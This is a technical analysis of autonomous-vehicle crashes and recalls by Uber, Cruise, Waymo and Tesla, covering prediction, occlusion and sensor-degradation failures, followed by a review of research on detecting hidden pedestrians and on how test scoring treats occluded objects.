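After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It dropped the one-second pause, allowed braking to soften a crash, and left Volvo's system on. It also put a second person back in the vehicle and restricted public testing to 25 mph. When Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake with more than 4 seconds left. Because that version included other changes and classified her correctly early on, the rerun can't show how much keeping earlier positions would have helped on its own.

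### Cruise and the articulated bus, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus made up of two rigid sections with a flexible joint between them. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. When the bus then slowed down, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would continue with it, so the car began to brake too late.

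Unlike in the trailer example, the software treated the two sections as connected, so a scene graph with a correct "joined to" link between them would have added nothing. The error was in how the software used the connection. Because the sections are joined, braking by the rear is near-conclusive evidence that the front is slowing too. The software instead inferred the motion of the rear section, which was in plain view, from the front section, which it could not see.

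Cruise did not publish the calculation, but a hypothetical example shows how a correct link can lead to this result. Suppose the software has two estimates of the bus's speed. The visible rear section appears to be moving at 4 m/s, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5 m/s. The front section was moving at 8 m/s when it disappeared from view two seconds ago. A standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error:

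- If the software allows for braking since then and gives the old figure an error of 2 m/s, the weights are 4 for the rear and 0.25 for the front. The combined speed is 4.2 m/s.
- If it treats the old figure as still accurate to 0.25 m/s, the weights are 4 and 16. The combined speed is 7.2 m/s.

In the second version, the car approaches a bus that is moving at little more than half the speed the software assumes. Any method that keeps hidden objects in memory, including those in the occlusion experiments discussed below, has to treat its estimate of an object as less certain the longer the object stays out of sight.

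A software release on 12 January 2023 had introduced the fault, and Cruise counted 300 affected systems. It updated all its vehicles on 25 March, two days after the collision, and determined that the same situation would not lead to another crash. It described the new software only as "a new release", so an outside reader can't tell whether Cruise changed how the software handles hidden sections in general or only how it handles articulated buses.

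### Waymo and the towed pickup, December 2023

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the ordinary lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) reports that both collisions occurred at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

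An ordinary trailer roughly follows the path of the vehicle ahead. This pickup was facing backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the rear. Because they were turned to one side, the pickup travelled at a constant angle and persistently to one side of the tow truck. If a pickup 5.5 metres long is towed at an angle of 20 degrees, its far end is 5.5 × sin 20°, or about 1.9 metres, out of line. With the tow truck in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, the pickup would extend roughly a metre into the next lane.

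Waymo wrote that its software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". This implies that the software had detected the pickup, but Waymo did not say what motion it predicted. The software may have linked the pickup to the tow truck but applied that relation too rigidly, expecting the pickup to swing back into line and soon leave the lane ahead clear. Or it may have lacked the relation altogether, as in the trailer example, and treated the pickup as an independent vehicle that was facing the wrong way and about to drive somewhere under its own power. Waymo's emphasis on the pickup "persistently not tracking behind" the tow truck makes the first explanation more likely but does not establish it.

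The second collision mainly shows that the first was not a random glitch. It is only weak evidence that the pickup was unusually hard to avoid, because two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. Two human drivers hitting it independently would suggest that more strongly. The second collision also shows the risk of a shared fault, since Waymo counted 444 systems with the affected software and the second car had still received no warning several minutes after the first contact.

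Waymo updated its fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. It called the configuration exceptionally rare. It discussed the events with NHTSA five times before its Safety Board decided to file the report in February 2024.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025–26

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and to wait until it turns off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media coverage of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached from a side street, stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

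Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". Waymo had designed its system to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had caused no known problem of this kind before the release. With the new method, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

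In these cases, the car at first responded correctly to the bus and was already stopping or standing still. The system then mistook the car for "impeding" the bus, and treated this as a reason to go. A bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave, so a waiting car does not hold it up.

The first event that Waymo attributes to this fault also took place on 22 September 2025, although Waymo doesn't identify it as the one in Atlanta. Waymo knew of no collisions and of 12 related traffic citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November. It installed a fix on 3,067 systems between 5 and 17 November. According to the recall report, the updated software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. This changes how the car chooses an action, so the fix could work even if the car still wrongly infers that it is in the way. The update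 also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not specify.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents by late November. In one, a car drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by The Robot Report. The district also wrote that five of the incidents came after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. In an email, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

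Another incident followed on 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after the fix was complete. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road in Austin, with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

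This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The preliminary findings don't suggest that the software classified the car as impeding the bus. The software was uncertain about the scene and requested help, as a system should to avoid an opaque failure. Its uncertainty was justified, but the wrong answer from a human removed it. Six vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped that morning, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles with human drivers. Accounts of the incident vary, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places the Waymo behind the bus. The NTSB had footage from the bus's cameras.

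On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

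Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's blog report *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The report also notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

Neither NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix nor Waymo's lack of citations since March shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period after it covers up to a year, including roughly nine months of school. If 10 incidents had occurred before the fix and 20 after, two-thirds would fall after it, yet the rate would have dropped from 5 to about 2.2 per school month. Changes in the number of cars and in reporting could shift those rates either way. A car can also pass a bus illegally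 without receiving a citation, as happened in the first event Waymo identified, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The later incidents show that the recall did not end the problem. They may have the same cause as the earlier ones or several different causes, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

### Three different errors under the name of prediction

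Cruise and Waymo both blamed prediction in their recall reports, but they used the word for quite different errors. Cruise attributed its crash to errors in predicting "the unique movements of articulated vehicles". Waymo cited a wrong forecast for the pickup and a new prediction method for the school buses.

With the articulated bus, part of the error was a wrong estimate of what the front section was doing at that moment, which is usually classed as a tracking error. The software's forecast for the rear section followed from that estimate. With the pickup, Waymo described an error in predicting future motion. With the school buses, a prediction about another road user fed into a rule about courtesy, which the software then ranked above the duty to wait. Better forecasts would have helped, but Waymo described its remedy as a change to that ranking.

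A missing relation may therefore explain the pickup case, but it is not the best summary of the others. Cruise's software used a real relation badly, and Waymo's inferred a nonexistent relation between its car and the school bus. In Tempe, the most damaging failure was more basic, as the software did not recognize that the object it had detected a moment earlier and the one it detected now were the same person.

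None of the three recall reports describes a road user hidden from the start or a sensor that stopped working properly. Separate crash and defect records cover those failures.

### Limits of recall filings and single cases

NHTSA can question a recall report, and did so repeatedly over the pickup, but the published report is still the manufacturer's account of its own product. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), in the version the company attached to the official form, lists its director of communications as the company's representative. Cruise called the filing voluntary and the crash "anomalous", but neither description is evidence of how often the software made the same mistake without hitting anything.

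The forms also lack most of what an engineer would need to diagnose the failures. Cruise entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause of the defect. Waymo did the same for the pickup and left the field blank for the school buses. The companies described causes elsewhere on the forms, but only in a few sentences, without sensor logs, confidence scores or the forecasts. Outsiders can't tell from this whether "prediction" was the right diagnosis, since an earlier mistake in detection or tracking could produce the same bad forecast.

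Another field is for any warning that can occur before the defect causes harm. It too is blank or marked "NR" in all three reports, so they can't show whether these failures were opaque in the full sense. The software may have given its forecast for the bus or the pickup a low probability that the planner didn't take into account, or it may have given a wrong forecast a high probability. The remedy would differ, because only in the first case was there a warning signal for a monitor to use.

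The Tempe investigators had much more evidence. Uber gave the NTSB its logs and a playback of the sensor data, and investigators compared the vehicle's recorded motion with separate data from Volvo's control modules. They also had video of the operator, her phone records, and the company's training and staffing history. If Uber had only filed a report like Cruise's, the public might have learned that the software "inaccurately predicted the movement" of a pedestrian, but little about the discarded positions, the one-second pause or the missing second operator.

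A single crash can't show how much each cause contributed. An attentive operator, a working Volvo braking system or earlier recognition of the pedestrian might each have prevented the death. In choosing a probable cause, the NTSB judged who was responsible for safety as well as what led to the crash. Uber's software in 2018 was also experimental, and its fault of discarding an object's history is weak evidence about the systems on the road in 2026.

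The four cases also cannot show how common such errors are. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA. Dividing a few known failures by that mileage would give only the rate of failures that came to light. The school-bus counts illustrate the difficulty of estimating a rate, because they cover different places, periods and kinds of event. Austin's schools documented 19 violations, Waymo listed 12 citations up to mid-November 2025, and Bot Mutiny found eight citations from Austin in the public part of NHTSA's summary.

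Which errors become known depends on who is monitoring the vehicles. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing cars, but few people would notice a robotaxi that misjudged a lorry and braked slightly late. The school-bus event of 22 September 2025 led to no collision or citation, and it appears in the recall report because Waymo found it through its own field monitoring.

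## Crash and defect reports: hidden pedestrians and impaired sensors

In those four episodes, the software had detected the road user it then misread. Three other US cases concern sensors whose view was blocked or impaired. In Santa Monica, a stopped SUV hid a child from a Waymo car. In San Francisco, the lidars on a Cruise car lost most of their view of an injured woman just in front of its bumper. A federal investigation of Tesla covers crashes in glare, fog and dust. A human driver was supervising in the Tesla crashes, but not in the other two cases.

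### Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left to head north on 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the southbound lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, moved to its front, and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

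The Waymo approached the queue from the front, so the Suburban, a tall SUV, stood between the Waymo and the gap. The girl also used a door on the side of her vehicle facing away from the Waymo. She came from the Waymo's left and hit its right-hand side, which suggests she was nearly clear of its path. She might have got across if the Waymo had approached slightly more slowly.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate investigation five days after the crash, says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB mentions no double parking and places the Suburban in an ordinary queue. Waymo's own crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), refers only to vehicles "stopped in the opposing lane of travel". The NTSB's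 account came later and is based on video, so it is probably more reliable about where the SUV stood. Other vehicles may still have been double-parked nearby.

The difference matters because the two scenes give a driver different clues. An SUV double-parked outside a school at drop-off time strongly suggests that a child is getting out. A line of cars at a stop sign looks like normal traffic, so a driver would have to infer from the place and time that parents might be letting children out.

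The two agencies' documents also bear on whether the car was speeding. According to the NTSB, the crash took place in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of an adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit, so 17 mph was legal at the point of impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB does not say it, and a car can go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at less than 1 m/s². A car that has just turned a corner would normally be speeding up. NHTSA plans to examine whether Waymo's cars keep to posted limits around schools. It asked the company how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, but the answer is blank in the public version of Waymo's reply.

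Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) argues that the car did better than a person would have. It says the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, fast braking spared her a much harder impact, since a collision at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph ((14/6)² ≈ 5.4).

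Outsiders can check only some of this. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking. The 6 mph impact speed also appears in the crash report, but Waymo supplied both figures. The company has not published the video, the exact moment of detection, or the inputs to its model, such as the reaction time assumed for a human driver. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed, but peer review of the method doesn't validate the inputs used for this crash. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, says in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should share the video, which could also show what the child was doing before she emerged.

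Even if the 14 mph figure is correct, it bears only on how well the car reacted. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's kind of model starts once the child is visible and leaves out whether the driver should already have been more careful. Waymo compares the car with a human "in this same situation", who is presumably also travelling at 17 mph. A driver who approached the queue at 10 mph could not have hit the girl at 14 mph, even without braking. The car could therefore have been going too fast before she became visible, even if it then detected her perfectly.

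Koopman contrasts a careful human with a robot that drives at the posted limit until it observes an imminent collision, but the NTSB later reported that this car was travelling 8 mph below the limit. The planner may have slowed for the children and the hidden gap, or the car may still have been gathering speed after its turn. No public document shows whether the software had marked the gap as unobserved or treated it as empty, so the crash can't yet count as an opaque failure. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. The safe speed past such a gap depends on sight lines and stopping distance, which the experiments on occlusion examine.

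After the collision, the Waymo stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi moved off before anyone could assess the scene.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the lane of an approaching Cruise car with no one inside and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

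Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on the aftermath together with a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied. The public version of the technical review also omits many details of the software as confidential. Even so, it contains far more than a recall report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its timelines with the law firm's. The main events, in seconds before or after the Cruise car touched the woman, were:

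| Time (s) | On the road | In the software |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman is walking on the pavement | Detects and tracks a pedestrian |
| −4.8 | She is about to stop in the Nissan's lane | Forecasts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Expects neither to enter the Cruise car's path |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her | Drops her track; later detections are intermittent |
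| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | She is lying just ahead | Detects "occupied space"; brakes and steers right |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a collision on the side |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Plans to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moves off with her underneath | Carries out the pullover |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion | Records a traction-control event |
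| 5.8 | One rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others | Enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | Stationary |

The first error came while the woman and the Nissan were both in plain view. The software checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's planned path. According to Exponent, it did not check whether they might collide with each other, even though its forecasts indicated that they might. This is a clear case of missing relational context, because the software tracked both road users correctly but missed the danger in their interaction. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate that the woman might enter the Cruise car's lane as a contributing factor.

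After the Nissan hit her, the software could no longer track her reliably. A simpler check for occupied space in front of the car triggered the brakes without identifying her as a person. Detecting occupancy rather than object classes has this advantage, but here the braking came too late to reduce the car's speed by more than half a mile per hour.

The sources disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed, would have prevented contact. But it also concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the car needed to brake. Cruise went further in its own summary, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman stresses that stopping in time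 was physically possible. Avoiding her probably required a response to the first collision, because a system that needs even a fraction of a second to process sensor data could not have braked just as she landed. Exponent thinks that a reasonable human driver would also have hit her.

In this case, too, how cautiously the car drove beforehand is a separate question from how fast it reacted. While the woman was walking across its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. That prediction was right, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise protect them.

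The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's software included a collision detection subsystem, which estimated where the car had been hit and how badly, then chose a response. To find the point of impact, it used the other party's tracked position just before contact. In those last moments, the woman was so low and close that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. Koopman calls this self-occlusion, meaning the car's own body blocks its sensors. Her tracked position was therefore wrong, and the subsystem placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

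The software treated a side collision as less severe than a frontal one, so its response was to pull over into the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop and stay put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop. Exponent identifies the wrong impact location as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor. The subsystem lacked the woman's location, but the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the subsystem treated everything other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user.

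The sensors still registered the pedestrian in several ways. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her, and the wheels later slipped as her body resisted the car. No part of the system combined this evidence to conclude that someone was underneath. The car eventually stopped because of the mismatch between the wheels, which the software had detected only as abnormal motion. According to the law firm's report, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

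This failure was fully opaque. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed to the crash, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand. An ordinary fault monitor would have had no fault to report. The woman was missing from the software's representation of the car's surroundings, although it had tracked her for more than half a minute.

Koopman argues that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of them should at least need remote staff's permission before moving. Cruise's car waited about a twentieth of a second before moving. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. In notes from an internal interview, one of them recalled, "You could see and hear the bumps", but the law firm could not interview that person to verify this. Exponent concludes that an attentive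 human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), number 23E-086, describes the defect as a tendency to pull over after some collisions when the car should stay put, for instance when a pedestrian is low on the ground in its path. Cruise wrote that with the new software the car would have remained stationary. The remedy updated the collision detection subsystem, and the report doesn't mention any change to how the car tracks a pedestrian after another vehicle hits them. As in Cruise's earlier recall, the field for warnings that might precede the defect reads "NR".

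In an earlier version of the filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million. At one such crash per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. At one per 100 million miles, it is about 5%. A single crash is not enough to determine which rate is closer, but it does not support the lower one.

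The case also shows that a company's first account can omit important facts. According to the law firm's report, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The law firm found no proof of intent to deceive, but its findings are still a good reason to wait for the investigators' analysis of the Santa Monica video.

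### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's FSD, a driver assistance system, relies entirely on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it also introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, suggests some details of how this works. For each of two versions, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA asks for the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, the classification threshold, and counts of correct and mistaken detections. These questions imply that a trained classifier scores how degraded the view is and triggers a response when the score passes a threshold. A threshold set too low produces false warnings or needless slowing on clear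 days, while one set too high lets the car drive into fog without a warning. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce false braking caused the system to miss more real cases.

It is difficult to tell from a camera's images alone whether its view is impaired. Mud on a lens leaves a dark patch that stays in the same place, but fog or glare can hide a car and leave what looks like a pale, empty road. Radar offers a cross-check, since a strong return with no matching object in the image suggests that the cameras have missed something. In its letter, NHTSA asks for all the material behind an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. NHTSA does not quote the document, and the document's title is weak evidence of what the tests found.

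NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) defined the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. It defines the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver, so NHTSA is now in effect investigating whether these failures were opaque.

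NHTSA's preliminary view is that, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. NHTSA writes that in each of these, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

The detector and the monitor can fail together because the same glare affects both. Suppose the monitor misses one degraded scene in ten. If its misses were independent of the detector's, it would still flag nine out of ten degraded scenes in which the detector lost a car, but it might flag very few of them if both tend to fail in the same scenes. The crashes can't show how common joint failures are, because there was usually no crash to investigate when the monitor worked and the driver took over in time.

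Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of November 2023 and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but Tesla did not say that it would have prevented them. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it, and the agency's concern extends to the updated monitor.

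Tesla has also worked on improving the images themselves. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the test results and a list of the vehicles that can use it. Glare is only one of the conditions in these crashes, though. Even if the method works as described, better processing of the light that reaches the camera can't reveal a car that fog or dust has completely hidden.

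Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate. The 3.2 million vehicles are those equipped with FSD, and some of their owners may rarely or never use it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, NHTSA requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would provide a denominator. NHTSA's documents also don't compare FSD with unaided drivers in the same conditions, and fog and low sun cause crashes for those drivers too.

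A human driver was supervising in all nine crashes and also failed to prevent them. Drivers can often see fog or glare, but they can't see whether the software still detects the car ahead. NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A warning just before impact is of little use to them. According to research that Exponent cites in its review of the Cruise crash, most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night.

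In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA is asking why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. The agency is also asking whether 15 public statements are accurate, including a Tesla post on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla states in small print on its website that FSD requires active supervision.

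Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA can end an engineering analysis by closing the case or seeking a recall, and the analysis is not itself a finding that a defect exists.

### Blind spots a system can and cannot calculate

In the Cruise crash, the system's object list did not include the woman under the car or indicate that anything was missing. In NHTSA's preliminary view, the Tesla systems likewise omitted the vehicle ahead without indicating that anything was missing. In Santa Monica, the public evidence establishes only that the SUV hid the child.

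The gaps also differ in how easily software could have marked them. A system that has the Suburban's position and shape can calculate which strip of road it hides, though not whether a child is there. The blind area around a car's own bumper is even easier to mark, because it depends mostly on the car's shape and where its sensors are. Engineers can measure it before the car drives, but Cruise's software lacked a record that a person had probably entered that area and had not come out. Fog has no fixed boundary. How far a camera can see through it may change from one second to the next, and the software has to estimate this from images the fog has degraded.

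Caution is also more disruptive in some of these cases than in others. A car that stays stationary after hitting a person may block a lane for a while, which is a minor problem when someone might be underneath. Slowing to walking pace beside every queue of cars would make a robotaxi impractical, so Waymo has to decide which queues call for it. Tesla has to decide how often it can warn drivers before they start to ignore the warnings.

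## Experiments on occlusion

Crash investigators rarely know what an automated vehicle's software had recorded about a hidden road user. In experiments, researchers can control what the software receives, repeat a situation, and compare the output with the true position of every road user. The results depend on how much of the hidden road user the sensors have already detected.

If the bus in the example hides only the child's legs, the sensors still receive some data from the child, but the detector may miss the child or put the bounding box in the wrong place. If the child was in plain view and then walked behind the bus, the sensors receive no data from the child, but the software has the child's earlier positions. The typical error is a dropped track, or a track that continues to a spot the child never reaches. If the child was already behind the bus when the car arrived, the software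 has no data about the child and normally outputs nothing.

A better detector helps only when part of a child is visible. Memory of earlier observations helps when the child has walked out of view. If the child was never in view, the car depends on clues from the surroundings or on a plan that allows for someone being there.

### Partly hidden pedestrians

Partial occlusion was a well-known weakness of pedestrian detectors by the early 2020s. Smajić (*Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, 2022) trained six common camera-based detectors and plotted their performance against 21 properties of the pedestrian or the image, such as distance, fog and brightness. The images came from a large synthetic dataset and CityPersons, a smaller set of real street scenes. The occlusion ratio, the share of a pedestrian that is hidden, was among the four factors that hurt detection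 most.

That ranking comes from a qualitative reading of the graphs, so it is better evidence that occlusion matters than of how much performance falls at a given occlusion ratio. The ratio is also hard to measure in real images, and Smajić used a separate model to estimate it for CityPersons. In four synthetic examples, the model estimated ratios of 0.12, 0.86, 0.50 and 0.43, while the true values were 0.22, 0.95, 0.68 and 0.38.

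Partial occlusion can make a detector place a box at the wrong distance. Software can estimate a pedestrian's distance from a single camera by finding where the person's feet meet the road. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and a pedestrian 15 metres away stands just behind a low wall that hides everything below 50 centimetres. If the software mistakes the lowest visible point for the feet, the line of sight through that point reaches the ground at 15 × 1.5/(1.5 − 0.5) = 22.5 metres, so the box is 7.5 metres too far away. Modern detectors also use other cues, and lidar measures distance directly, so the error is usually smaller.

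Partial occlusion also tends to lower a detection's confidence score. If the software ignores detections that score below 0.3, a half-hidden pedestrian detected at 0.28 is left off the object list. Even at a higher score, the pedestrian's detection can be lost when the software removes overlapping boxes.

### How scoring rules treat hidden objects

Whether a missing pedestrian counts as an error depends on the rules of the test. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices that determine what counts as a correct detection, a false alarm or a miss. In one example, a system detects only the rear end of a lorry. If the lorry is 12 metres long and the detected box covers the last 4 metres, the detected and true boxes have centres 4 metres apart and an IoU of 0.33. Under a common limit of 2 metres between centres, the test records both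 a miss and a false alarm, although the car behind has located the rear end exactly.

In another example, a cyclist behind a lorry is visible to a drone that provides the reference data but not to the car. Hoss gives arguments for and against counting the undetected cyclist as a miss. The car might have tracked the cyclist before the lorry got in the way, or picked up radar reflections from under the lorry. But detecting the cyclist may be unnecessary if the planner always assumes that someone could be behind a lorry.

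Testers don't always report which choice they made. Hoss discloses that an earlier drone study he worked on removed every moment when an object was even slightly occluded, and didn't report doing so. The study aimed to model errors in the positions of detected objects, so the exclusion was reasonable, but a reader could have assumed the results covered occluded objects too.

Papais et al. found 266,000 boxes in nuScenes that contain no lidar or radar points and are left out of standard scoring. They also reconstructed another 130,000 boxes for objects that had dropped out of the annotations. Together, these make up about 30% of their extended set of 1.33 million boxes. Some of the objects were out of sensor range rather than behind something else, and the count includes movable objects such as barriers.

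The standard scoring rules also penalise a system for remembering hidden agents. If it correctly reports one, the box matches nothing in the reference list and counts as a false alarm. Suppose there are ten agents around a car, three of them fully hidden. A detector that reports only the seven visible ones gets perfect recall and precision, while one that correctly reports all ten gets a precision of only 70%. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles hidden agents, and developers who tune a system to the score have a reason to make it discard agents once they are hidden.

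### Remembering an agent that disappears

BeyondSight, which Papais et al. published in July 2026, adds memory to SparseDrive, the end-to-end planner that dropped a hidden road user in the example described earlier. BeyondSight updates its list of agents in three steps each time new images arrive:

1. It moves every existing entry forward according to the agent's earlier motion, without using the new images. If a cyclist was riding at 4 m/s when a van hid them, the entry moves on by about 2 metres in half a second.
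2. It refines these entries using the new images and adds entries for new agents. Training for this step uses only visible agents, so the network has no incentive to find a cyclist in images that don't show one.
3. It merges the results. For each agent, it keeps whichever version has the higher confidence, from step 1 or step 2, and refines it again.

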